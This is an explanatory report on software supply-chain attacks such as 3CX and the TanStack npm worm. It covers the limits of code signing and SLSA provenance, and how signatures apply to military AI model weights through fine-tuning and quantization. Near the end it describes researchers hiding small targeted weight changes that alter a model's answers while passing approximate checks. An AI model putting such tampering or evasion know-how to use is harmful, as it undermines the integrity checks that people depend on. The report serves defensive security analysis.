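The Windows version of the infected app contained two altered libraries, ffmpeg and d3dcompiler. The attackers had added encrypted code to d3dcompiler, a Microsoft graphics library. Windows still showed that file as validly signed by Microsoft, as the analyst Will Dormann pointed out in SC Media's *3CX breach highlights Windows flaw with non-mandatory fix*. The attackers did not need Microsoft's key because they put their code in a part of the file that the signature does not cover.

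A Windows program usually carries its signature inside the file. The signer can't include the signature in the hash, because it does not exist until the hash has been computed. Windows therefore leaves certain parts of the file out of the calculation, which Microsoft's *MS13-098* (2013) lists:

| Part of the file | Does the hash cover it? |
|---|---|
| Program code and its data | Yes |
| The file's checksum | No |
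| The fields giving the position and size of the certificate table | No |
| The certificate table, which holds the signature | No |

Windows rejects a file if anything follows the certificate table, but an attacker can add data to the end of the file and increase the table's recorded size to include it. The signature remains valid because the hash covers neither the table nor its size field.

Microsoft learned of this trick from attacks on installers that download a second program. The installers' developers had stored the download address in the certificate table so that they could sign an installer once and produce different versions of it. Attackers changed the address without invalidating the signature, and the installers downloaded malware and ran it without checking it.

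In December 2013 Microsoft released a stricter check that treats a file as unsigned if any data follows the signature in the table. It planned to turn the check on for everyone in June 2014, once developers had changed their installers, but the check is still optional. BornCity's *Additional information about the compromised 3CX desktop app* says users have to turn it on by hand, and cites a report that Windows 11 removes the setting. Legitimate software still relies on being able to store data after the signature. *Exploring CVE-2013-3900* (McMillan, 2023) found an installer that kept its own identification data there, and Windows no longer showed the installer as signed once the stricter check was on. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded in February 2025 that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw, according to GCVE's *CVE-2013-3900*.

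The stricter check would probably not have stopped the 3CX attack. McMillan expected a warning after turning it on, but the only visible difference was that the file's properties no longer listed a signature. The altered Microsoft library also did nothing by itself, and Microsoft's signature mainly made it look harmless. The malicious copy of ffmpeg, which had come through 3CX's own build, had to load the library and decrypt the code hidden in it.

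Microsoft acknowledges that even with the stricter check, a developer can put unverified data inside the signature structure. A field radio can avoid the whole problem if its maker sends the signature as a separate file and the radio hashes every byte of the update.

### Why Apple approved the Mac version

The infected Mac app had a valid 3CX signature, and Apple had notarized it after scanning it and finding no malware. Wardle says the attackers submitted the app to Apple, though 3CX might have submitted it as part of an ordinary release.

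The malware was hard to find. The app was almost 400 megabytes, and the malicious code was in one library deep inside it. The attackers disguised the text in that code, including the web addresses it contacted. They infected only the half of the library meant for Intel processors, so a test on a Mac with an Apple chip would have run the clean half. The code also stopped if it could not find a file that the 3CX app normally creates. Wardle thinks this check was meant to keep the code from running on an analyst's computer. On 29 March, the day the attack became public, none of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal flagged the Mac installer.

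Apple had made this mistake before. Objective-See, Wardle's organisation, had found that Apple notarized copies of Shlayer, a common type of Mac malware. Notarization means that one scan found no malware, so it is weak evidence that software is free of malware the scanner's makers have never seen.

At 3CX the approval also covered only the first stage. That stage could download and start a second program, which had no developer certificate and was not notarized, according to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Smooth Operator*. Apple later revoked the 3CX app's certificate, which also cancelled its notarization, according to Objective-See (2023).

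### A week of dismissed alarms

Some security products did catch the Windows version. From 22 March, SentinelOne's software blocked the 3CX app and removed it from customers' computers. When customers asked about this on 3CX's forum, moderators treated it as SentinelOne's mistake and told them to contact that company. The warnings continued for a week before CrowdStrike confirmed that the activity was malicious.

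3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later said the company had checked its app on VirusTotal, got an "all clear" and concluded that SentinelOne was wrong, according to CRN's *3CX Attack Shows The Dangers Of ‘Alert Fatigue’ For Cybersecurity*. The check was a poor test of the alarm because VirusTotal's antivirus programs had looked for known signs of malware in the file, while SentinelOne's software had reacted to what the app did when it ran. ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* reports that Galea also said 3CX first heard of the problem on the evening of 29 March, but the forum posts had begun a week earlier.

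Palo Alto Networks, which sells a competing product, describes a similar reaction from its own customers in *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The company's software blocked the update several days before the attack became public. One customer complained, "You demolished my call center." The company's researchers took almost a day to work out what the software had detected, and some customers overrode the block in the meantime. This is marketing material, but it fits what happened with SentinelOne.

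It was reasonable to suspect a false alarm. Suppose one update in 100,000 is infected, and a security product flags 90% of infected updates but also one clean update in 10,000. Out of 100 million updates, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Only about 8% of its alarms would be real, so someone who dismissed an alarm would usually be right.

If a second product's errors are independent of the first's, it will also flag 810 of the 900 infected updates but only about one of the 10,000 clean ones, so an update that both flag is almost certainly infected. In practice the errors are not fully independent, because security products look for similar behaviour. But at least two products had blocked the 3CX app before 29 March, and 3CX was better placed than any one customer to find this out.

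The signature was probably only part of the reason people trusted the app. Greg Notch of the security company Expel told CRN that users had seen false alarms before and expected to have 3CX's software on their computers, so they assumed the security product was wrong to flag it. A valid signature was no reason to dismiss the new alarms, because an update from a tampered build has one too.

3CX staff now monitor a forum section called *Security / Anti Virus Alerts* and pass reports to the company whose product raised the alarm. That is better than leaving customers to contact the security company themselves, but that company can't inspect 3CX's build servers.

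### How many customers were harmed?

3CX says it has more than 600,000 customer organisations and 12 million users. Its customers include American Express, Toyota and the UK's National Health Service. Galea thought hundreds of thousands of customers had probably downloaded the infected app, but there is no published count.

The compromised 3CX app installed a program that stole information such as browser history, and on a small number of computers the attackers added a more capable backdoor, Gopuram. Kaspersky's *Cryptocurrency companies targeted via Gopuram malware through the 3CX attack* (2023) found Gopuram on fewer than ten of its customers' machines and noted that the attackers were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that they also targeted the defence sector. When Zetter wrote in April 2023, there was no evidence that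 they had stolen any cryptocurrency.

MITRE also reports that the malware picked a random date one to four weeks ahead and did nothing until then. It probably never became active on many computers, because the attack became public in the same month that customers began to download the app.

The X_TRADER installer reached far fewer people. Trading Technologies confirmed 97 downloads, one of which gave the attackers a route to 3CX's customers. Besides 3CX, Symantec found four affected organisations, two in the energy sector (one in the United States and one in Europe) and two in financial trading. Symantec does not know what, if anything, the attackers did in those four organisations' networks.

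### Was Trading Technologies a supplier to 3CX?

Trading Technologies objected to calling its part in the case a supply-chain attack. In The Record's *Mandiant* article, the company said that 3CX was neither its vendor nor its customer, and that it had no idea why a 3CX employee would have downloaded X_TRADER. It also said it had stopped hosting the program after early 2020, but later told Zetter that the altered installer had been on its site from November 2021 to August 2022.

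The objection is correct about the two companies' relationship. The Record defines a supply-chain attack as one that enters a victim's network through a trusted third party already present there. X_TRADER was on an employee's own computer, so by that definition Trading Technologies was not part of 3CX's supply chain. But Trading Technologies did supply the software to the employee, and the attackers exploited the employee's trust in it. The term "supply-chain attack" fits what they did to X_TRADER's users, including this employee, better than it fits the link between the two companies.

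The distinction makes little difference to anyone who relies on 3CX's signature. Even if 3CX had checked the security of all its suppliers, it would not have checked Trading Technologies, which was not one of them. Its signature depended on the security of every machine with access to the build servers, including a personal computer with a program unrelated to telephones. North Korean hackers also have other ways to infect such computers. Krebs describes a fake HSBC job offer that delivered malware very similar to that used against 3CX.

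Suppose that 50 employees of a radio maker can connect to its network from home, and that each of their computers has a 1% chance of infection in a year. If an intruder can get from any of them to the build server, the chance that at least one gives an attacker a way in is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^50 ≈ 0.39.

If only three of those computers can be used to reach the build server, the chance falls to about 3%. But the maker has to block indirect routes too, since the attackers at 3CX went through several other machines before reaching the build server.

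## Would a signed record of how software was built have stopped these attacks?

SolarWinds and 3CX both signed malware that had entered their software during the build. Their signatures identified the company but not the source code or machines used to build the file. The main reform since SolarWinds is to add a provenance record, a signed statement of which pipeline produced a file and from which source. A customer who checks the record can refuse a file that came from a different pipeline or source, even if it has the company's signature.

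The best-known rules for these records come from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Google proposed it in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it, according to Wiz's *What is the SLSA Framework?* These records do not stop every attack. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package versions that had valid provenance records.

### What a record contains

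SLSA recommends the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about how a piece of software came to be. Here is a shortened record that the radio maker's build service might issue for update F, with fields that SLSA defines:

| Field | Example | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The name and SHA-256 hash of F | Compares the hash with that of the file it received |
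| buildType | Standard firmware build, version 1 | Checks that this is the expected kind of build |
| externalParameters | Repository "radio-firmware", branch "main" | Compares them with the expected values and rejects any unfamiliar ones |
| resolvedDependencies | The exact version of the source code, and the compiler | Can compare the source version with the one that reviewers approved |
| builder.id | The radio maker's build service | Checks that it trusts this service and that the signer may sign for it |
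| invocationId | Build 4127 | Nothing, but investigators can use it to find the logs |

The external parameters are the settings that a user of the build service can choose. An attacker who can start a build might choose a different repository, so the verifier has to check them. The full rule is longer than the one for a plain signature:

> A verifier accepts F if a signer trusted for this builder signed the record, the record contains F's hash, and the builder, build type and external parameters are as expected.

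A radio that only checked whether a file had a valid record would accept one that an attacker had built openly from another repository. SLSA's first version described how suppliers should produce records but not how customers should check them. Version 1.0 later added guidance on checking and acknowledged that most of the threats SLSA covers remain unless someone compares the record with what they expected.

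The record also has gaps. SLSA requires only a best effort to list everything the build downloaded. It doesn't require a list of what the build took from shared caches, which store files from earlier builds so that later ones run faster, so the verifier has to trust the build service to keep its caches clean.

### Signing without a long-term key

A supplier that keeps one signing key for years gives thieves something to steal. Sigstore, a free signing service used mainly for open-source software, replaces it with a key that exists for only one signing:

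1. The build service gives the running job a token, a short-lived credential that identifies the job's repository and workflow.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to that workflow and expires within minutes.
4. The job signs the record and discards the private key.
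5. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, which shows that it dates from the certificate's short life.

The log also lets a project look up every signature made in its name.

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepts the same kind of token for uploads, an arrangement it calls trusted publishing. As Datadog Security Labs explains, a package's owner registers the repository or workflow that may publish it, and npm checks each upload against that entry. The owner no longer has to store a permanent publishing token.

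### Three levels of trust in the build

A record is only as reliable as the system that issues it, so SLSA sorts builds into three levels. At Level 1 a record exists, but an attacker who controls the build can easily forge it. At Level 2 a hosted build service signs the record. At Level 3 the service must also isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing key.

*From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a conference presentation, offers a practical test, which is whether a build job that an attacker has completely taken over can still produce a trusted record. At Level 3, it should not be able to. At Level 2, according to SLSA (2026), the customer has to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, because any of them could compromise the build. At Level 3, the customer has to trust the platform instead.

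### The TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026).

TanStack's *Postmortem* explains how it happened. The attacker proposed a change to one of TanStack's repositories, as anyone can do with an open-source project. An automated workflow ran the proposed code to measure its effect on the size of a package. The workflow's author had tried to restrict such code, but it still altered a cache that the release workflow also used. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, so nothing suspicious was visible, but the altered cache remained.

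Almost eight hours later, TanStack's maintainers accepted two unrelated changes, and each one started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered cache, so the attacker's code ran as part of the release. That code took a short-lived publishing credential from the computer's memory and uploaded packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the attacker's code made the tests fail.

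All the packages had valid provenance records that named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. Installing one started a program that stole passwords and keys, then used them to infect other packages the victim maintained. SLSA reports that this worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The victims included OpenAI, whose signing keys the worm exposed, and the software company Grafana Labs. Grafana Labs reports in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the incident did not go beyond its GitHub environment, where it keeps its code.

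An outsider raised the alarm about 20 minutes after the last upload. TanStack had no alert of its own for unexpected releases. The postmortem's summary credits Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity, but its timeline credits a researcher with the username carlini, who posted a full analysis that listed 14 of the 42 packages. Kurmi published an alert the same day about at least five packages (*TanStack npm Packages Compromised*, 2026), so the two may have found the attack independently.

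People could still install the malware after its quick discovery. npm doesn't let maintainers delete a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's security team to remove almost all of the malicious versions. TanStack says this kept the malware available for hours longer.

### Did the records meet Level 3?

Several reports said that the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 records. The signatures on the records were valid, but the claim about the level was wrong. According to SLSA, npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 has three isolation requirements, and the attack violated all of them:

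- One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build must not be able to influence the environment of the next.

The SLSA project has an interest in defending its highest level, but TanStack's account supports the project's factual claims. Code from an untrusted proposal entered the release workflow through a shared cache and could read a credential that should have been inaccessible to it.

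Under SLSA, the builder named in the record is meant to determine the build's level, so a verifier has to find out what that builder guarantees. A valid signature can't establish the level. The TanStack records named GitHub's ordinary hosted service. Projects can reach Level 3 on GitHub by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but they then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

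SLSA says a Level 3 platform would have prevented this attack. That is probably right, since TanStack found that the attack needed all three weaknesses it exploited, including the shared cache. But the setting that let a stranger's code run with the project's privileges is outside SLSA's scope. Microsoft (2026) reports that in July 2026 the same mistake exposed a stored access token belonging to AsyncAPI, another open-source project. The attackers used the token to change branches that published automatically, and the project's legitimate release workflows then published the infected packages.

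### Did provenance fail, or did people misread it?

Anyone who treated the TanStack records as a sign of safety was misled. Checking them more carefully would not have helped, because the builder, repository and workflow were all the expected ones. The same problem arose in August 2026, when attackers published ten malicious versions of a tool for web developers, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

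The other reading is that provenance worked as specified and people expected too much of it. A case from September 2026 supports this. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how someone used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes to publish malware in a small npm package. The attacker, who could already change the project's main branch, changed the release workflow to publish without anyone's involvement. The provenance record correctly identified the attacker's change to the source. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, said, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

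This defence fits the September case better than TanStack. TanStack's main branch was clean, but the packages contained a 2.3-megabyte malicious program that wasn't in it. A customer who concluded from the record that the package matched the source was wrong, although tracing software to its source is a main purpose of SLSA. At Level 2, SLSA does not guarantee that match if hostile code gets into the build. The records met the standard, but a customer would reasonably expect more from a document that identifies the source code.

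The two attacks also need different remedies. Level 3 isolation would not have stopped the September attacker, who used the pipeline with a maintainer's permissions. Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a separate set of levels for source code, with records of who made each change and whether the project's review rules applied. A customer who required a second person's review of every change could have rejected the September release. That rule would not have caught the TanStack packages, because the malicious code never entered the repository.

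Ethersphere makes software for a decentralised storage network. In November 2026 attackers used its own release automation to publish malicious versions of its bee-js library and Swarm Desktop app, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026). A maintainer blamed stolen build-system credentials, while Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2 Backdoor* (2026) refers to compromised maintainer accounts. In either case, a record naming Ethersphere's release automation as the builder would have been accurate, so checking the builder would not have exposed the attack.

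Few people seem to have installed the Ethersphere malware. Socket roughly estimates that people and automated scanners downloaded the library about ten times, and the app's download count reached 65. But the app's updater could offer the malicious version to some users within about ten minutes of its release, and the project took about eight and a half hours to withdraw it. The maintainers then released a clean version with a new signing certificate.

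### What the records still contributed

TanStack's release workflow had no permanent npm token to steal. The attacker took a short-lived credential, so they could not use it to publish more malware weeks later.

The drawback is that any code running in the workflow can get such a credential. In its postmortem, TanStack complains that nobody reviews individual releases under this arrangement. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that after the attack some developers called trusted publishing a double-edged sword, because one compromised workflow can publish every package tied to its repository. TanStack was considering either requiring a person's approval for each release or detecting releases that come from an unexpected step in the workflow.

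Provenance also makes an attack easier to trace. Sigstore's public log still holds the record of the September attack, which identifies the change the attacker made. Investigators can use that record to find the account and the time, which nobody could do with the signatures on Stuxnet's drivers.

In the TanStack case, the uploads came from two runs of the release workflow, and both runs failed. Ordinary tools for checking provenance don't check whether the run succeeded. SLSA argues that an alert for releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. The two runs failed eight and six seconds after their packages began to appear on npm. If npm had held each upload until the run finished and rejected anything from a failed run, it would have blocked all 84 versions. But the runs failed only because the malware broke the tests, and TanStack admits that a more careful attacker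 would have avoided breaking them.

Finally, records help protect customers from impostor packages if they know which repository to expect. An attacker who publishes a package under a misleading name can't produce a record showing that it came from a repository the attacker doesn't control.

### Applying provenance to the earlier attacks

Suppose that each supplier had issued provenance records and that the attackers had used the same methods as they did in reality:

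| Attack | Record for the malicious file | Would a check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Probably none, if the attackers signed the drivers outside Realtek's and JMicron's build systems | Yes, if Windows had required a record |
| ASUS | None for the altered installer | Yes, if Live Update had required a record |
| SolarWinds | A valid one, naming the clean source | No at Level 2, and only possibly at Level 3 |
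| X_TRADER | None if the attackers altered a finished installer, but possibly a valid one if they used the build system | Only in the first case |
| 3CX | A valid one from 3CX's own build servers | No at Level 2, and only possibly at Level 3 |

A signed build record works best against attackers who have a company's key but not access to its build system. The people behind Stuxnet could sign as Realtek, but if such a record had been required, they would also have needed one from Realtek's build system. The ASUS attackers altered an installer from 2015, which changed its hash, so it would no longer have matched its original record.

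A signed build record could have stopped Stuxnet or the Live Update attack only if checking it had been compulsory. The Windows versions that Stuxnet infected did not even require a signature, and Live Update may not have checked for one.

SLSA lists SolarWinds among the attacks that its framework could have prevented, but its more detailed explanation says only that the higher levels would have made the attack harder. That caution is justified because Level 3 protects builds from each other, whereas SUNSPOT was on the build server itself. Even if SolarWinds had used a fresh environment for each build, as it does now, an intruder who controlled the platform could have infected every environment, and the platform would still have signed a record that named the clean source.

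The record would still have helped anyone who could repeat the build, because it would have identified the exact source version to use. SLSA lists rebuilding as one purpose of provenance. Independent rebuilders would also have avoided TanStack's poisoned cache, since they use their own machines.

At 3CX the attackers also reached the build servers, so the infected apps would probably have come with valid provenance records. Those records would not have covered X_TRADER, which was not part of 3CX's software. A program's SLSA level also does not apply to its components. A Level 3 program can contain a library with no provenance record, so the customer has to check each component separately.

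### Buying software with provenance

An armed force that buys a radio usually can't see the maker's repository. SLSA acknowledges that customers of closed-source products have no public source to compare with the record, so they have to judge the supplier's claims instead. It suggests requiring SLSA in the contract or asking for certification by an independent auditor. SLSA's *Verifying build platforms* adds that customers can't trust a platform at Level 3 without proof that its builds are isolated and that nobody can forge its records. After TanStack, a contract that asked only for "valid SLSA provenance" would be too vague. The contract should name the level, the accepted builders and the evidence that those builders meet the requirements.

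A depot could verify the records for the update and its ingredients on the radio's behalf, then sign a short statement that the update meets the armed force's rules. SLSA has a standard format for such statements, the Verification Summary Attestation. The radio would need to check only that statement and the hash of F, which is practical without an internet connection. But anyone who could sign in the depot's name could approve a malicious update for every radio, so the armed force would have to protect the depot's signing system as carefully as the maker's.

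## What would a signature on a military model release cover?

The maker of a radio update usually signs the same bytes that the radio will run. An AI model is more likely to change before it is used. One company trains it, another adapts it to a military task and compresses it for the available hardware, and a unit in the field may choose some of the settings. Each change produces new files that the first company's signature doesn't cover.

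### What US rules require

The US Department of Defense's policy on weapons with autonomous functions, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. Its definition of a failure includes enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, so designers have to consider attacks like the one on SolarWinds. But the directive doesn't mention digital signatures or model weights.

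The directive deals with changes mainly through testing. After a weapon's first operational tests, any change requires appropriate testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from those the officials approved. These rules work only if somebody notices that a weapon is running different files from the ones that passed the tests. Comparing hashes would reveal this, but the directive doesn't require it. The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to a model that summarises intelligence reports in a headquarters.

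A newer rule from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) comes closer to requiring signatures. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September and requires machine-readable evidence of the components, build and security of all software on the department's networks. For "covered software", the evidence must include provenance and "a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody". In practice that means signatures, although that paragraph of the rule doesn't name a format.

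The same paragraph refers to software and its components but doesn't mention weights. One could argue that weights are a component of the program that loads them, or that they are data, since no compiler produced them. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) quotes a separate passage on AI that requires a record of the models and significant datasets used "to generate or test software". That covers a model that helped write a drone's code, but it doesn't clearly cover a model that the drone runs, even though the passage lists the traceability of "AI-driven components" among its aims. So neither the directive nor these parts of the instruction plainly require a supplier to sign a model's weights.

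How the department reads "software" also affects models that a contractor downloads from the internet. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that the instruction requires a risk assessment of every third-party and open-source component, including how trustworthy its source is and whether a foreign power might influence it. If weights count as a component, a contractor who adapts a public model has to assess that model's risks.

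The department may have to settle such questions quickly. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. To save time, the September instruction tells officials to accept the standard evidence another part of the department has produced, without repeating the assessment. If that evidence is false, the error will spread to everyone who relies on it.

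### A signed list of hashes

The software industry already has a standard for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation, which also maintains SLSA, released the first full version of its signing tool in April 2025. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the tool works with models of any format and size. Two months later, staff of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer described the underlying specification in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

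A model release can contain dozens of files, and the tool covers them all with one signature. It hashes each file and writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of each file's path and hash. The supplier then signs the manifest with a long-term key or through Sigstore. According to the tool's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the recipient's tool verifies the release by checking the signature, then recomputing the hashes and comparing them with the manifest.

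NVIDIA signs the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. The manifest and signature are in a bundle separate from the model's files. This avoids the trick used against 3CX's customers, in which attackers hid code in a part of a Windows file that the signature didn't cover.

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* says that checking a model's signature confirms that NVIDIA published the model and that nobody has tampered with it. As a separate test, NVIDIA's software compares each download with a checksum, which is an unsigned hash. A checksum catches a damaged download but doesn't stop an attacker who can replace both the file and the checksum.

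An intruder could change the weights between training and signing, so the tool's documentation goes slightly too far when it concludes from a trusted signature that nobody has tampered with the model "after training". The signature also protects only the files listed in the manifest. If the software that runs the model reads an unlisted file from the same folder, an attacker can alter that file without invalidating the signature, so a careful verifier would reject any unlisted file.

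### From the developer's weights to the drone

Suppose a company trains a model with 1 billion weights to find vehicles in aerial photographs. It stores each weight in 16 bits and signs the resulting 2-gigabyte file, W. A defence contractor then fine-tunes the model, training it further on pictures of military vehicles, and gets a new file, W2.

The drone's processor has too little memory for W2, so the contractor quantizes the model, storing each weight in about 4 bits. The resulting file, Q, is roughly half a gigabyte. Finally, the contractor writes a short settings file. The model scores each object in view from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles an armoured vehicle, and the settings file sets the drone to report a target if the score is at least 0.90.

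| Step | Resulting file | Does the developer's signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains and signs the model | W, 2 GB | Yes |
| The contractor fine-tunes it | W2, 2 GB | No, the signature stops applying here |
| The contractor quantizes it | Q, about 0.5 GB | No |
| The contractor sets the threshold | Settings, under 1 KB | No |

The drone holds only the last two files, so it can't use the developer's signature. W2 would fail a check against that signature just as a sabotaged file would, so the failure can't distinguish the contractor's work from an attacker's. The contractor therefore has to sign the new files.

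OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large general-purpose model is usually not the team that deploys it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) states that every round of fine-tuning or quantization requires new hashes and a new signature.

Fine-tuning can also leave the developer's signature valid, which may be more misleading. With a method called low-rank adaptation, the contractor leaves W unchanged and trains an adapter, a small extra set of numbers that the software combines with the weights. W still passes the check, but the model behaves differently. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel argue that a verifier has to check the base weights, the adapter and the link between them. If a display showed only "weights: signature valid", a soldier could not tell from it that an adapter was in use.

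### Who could sign, and for what

Several people could sign part of the drone's release, and each knows something different about it:

| Signer | What the signer could truthfully attest | What the signer can't vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | "We released W" | Anything done to W afterwards |
| Contractor | "We made Q from W, using this data and these tools" | Whether W was sound to begin with |
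| Test authority | "Q passed these tests on this drone with these settings" | Situations that the tests didn't include |
| Commander | "My unit may use this release in this area until this date" | Whether Q really came from W |

Spoczynski and Melara count six kinds of party with a stake in a model, from training data suppliers to regulators, and consider a single signature inadequate for them. They worry that checking many signatures could become slow. This seems a minor problem for the drone, which has to hash Q only once and can then check every signature against that short hash.

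The test authority's signature is the most useful to the unit, but only if the authority tested Q itself. Contractors may find it easier to demonstrate W2 on a large computer because it runs faster there and engineers can inspect it. Quantizing W2 to produce Q changes the weights, so good results for W2 don't prove that Q behaves the same way. The signed statement should therefore include the hash of Q, the settings version and the drone type.

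A commander's signature records a decision to use the system. Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to use autonomous weapons consistently with their testing and certification, and a signed authorisation would document which release the commander approved. The signature adds no technical check if the commander signs whatever hash the contractor supplies.

That leaves the contractor's claim that Q came from W. The other signers can't confirm it by inspecting Q, and it matters because any earlier review of the weights covered W or W2, not Q.

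### Can anyone check that the quantized file matches?

As with the SolarWinds updates, a valid signature on Q doesn't prove that the contractor's machines made it faithfully from the approved weights. Liu and Tsai argue that an outsider who doesn't want to rely on the signer has to repeat the quantization and compare the hashes. This applies the idea of a reproducible build to weights instead of code.

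They measured how often the public could do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that offered files in GGUF, a common format for running quantized models on ordinary computers. Two turned out to contain no suitable weights. For one file in each of the other 198, they looked for four things:

- the original weights
- the calibration file, if the publisher had used one (it records which weights matter most, so that the quantization program can preserve them more exactly)
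- the version of the quantization program
- details of how someone had built that program, such as the compiler and the type of processor

None of the 198 had all four. In 148 cases, only the version and build details were missing, and the other 50 also lacked the original weights or the calibration file.

None of the 198 files passed, but GGUF has no field for build details, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. The researchers also searched the publishers' written descriptions. Nineteen included the version of the program, and none included the compiler, the processor type or the compiler setting that turned out to matter. The census measures only what publishers disclose, so many of the files might still be reproducible.

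To find out, Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version from each of four repositories. All four repositories belonged to one publisher, which discloses more than most and had posted the original weights, the calibration files and the program's version. Using only the published description, the researchers reproduced one of the eight files.

One missing item was the recipe, which specifies the precision of each tensor, or table of weights. A model has several hundred tensors, and a file labelled "4-bit" keeps some of them at higher precision. The finished file's header shows which ones, but the label doesn't. With the recipe and the right compiler setting, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86, the type of processor in most PCs, and five matched on an Arm processor. Two of the three mismatches on Arm were harmless because the files differed only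 in the bytes they used to represent blocks of zeros.

The remaining file failed on both processors. The publisher had made it with an older version of the program, whose build depended on the processor of the machine that compiled it. The researchers tried six builds and reproduced at most half of the tensors. If a contractor doesn't record such details, an armed force may not be able to reconstruct them later.

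The same approach worked for a model from another company. In a 4-bit version of IBM's Granite, 263 of the 363 tensors matched without the recipe and all 363 matched with it.

### The compiler setting

In these files, quantization divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale, and stores each weight as a small whole number called a code. The drone multiplies each code by its block's scale to recover an approximate weight (some formats also add an offset).

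A 1% difference in the scale can change the code stored for a weight. Suppose the weight is 0.131. If the scale is 0.0200, the program divides the weight by the scale, gets 6.55 and rounds it to the code 7, which the drone converts back to 0.1400. If the scale is 0.0202, the division gives 6.49, so the program stores the code 6 and the drone converts it to 0.1212.

The program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. The search involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. A processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can do both in one operation and round once. Compilers choose between the two, and choosing the single operation is called floating-point contraction.

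Here is the effect with numbers rounded to three digits. Let a = 1.23, b = 1.11 and c = −1.36. The exact product of a and b is 1.3653.

> Two roundings: 1.3653 becomes 1.37, and 1.37 − 1.36 = 0.01
>
> One rounding: 1.3653 − 1.36 = 0.0053

Real processors keep far more digits, so the two answers rarely differ enough to matter. But when two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference can change which one the program keeps.

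Liu and Tsai quantized one model on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor. Each machine gave the same result every time, but with default settings the two machines' results differed in three of the four formats tested. When Liu and Tsai switched contraction off with the compiler option -ffp-contract=off, the results matched in all four. The x86 machine's standard build didn't use contraction, so on that machine the option made no difference and the recipe was enough to reproduce the seven files.

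The fix barely affects the model's quality. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error. A developer proposed making the option standard in llama.cpp, the program the researchers used, but the project had not accepted the change by September 2026.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. The researchers reran the model on the publisher's sample text, but none of the 186 entries they computed exactly matched the published ones. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, yet using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A contractor would therefore have to hand over the calibration file itself and include its hash in a signed record.

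### Why a near match is not enough

An armed force that can't reproduce Q exactly might accept a file that is nearly the same. Liu and Tsai tested how much an attacker could hide that way. Honest builds on different machines differed in a small share of the weights, usually by tiny amounts. A checker who allowed for these differences but didn't know which kind of machine had produced the file could miss random changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, or about 2 million changes in a model with 1.5 billion weights.

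Random changes are unlikely to help an attacker much, but the researchers also tested targeted ones. They altered only the weights associated with a single word, keeping each change too small to raise an alarm. Afterwards the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack failed in another test, where the model's answer to a simple sum stayed the same. An exact comparison would have caught all these changes.

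Checking a random sample of the file saves less work than one might expect. If an attacker has changed m of a file's N blocks and the checker recreates k of them at random, the chance of finding a changed block is at least

1 − e^(−km/N).

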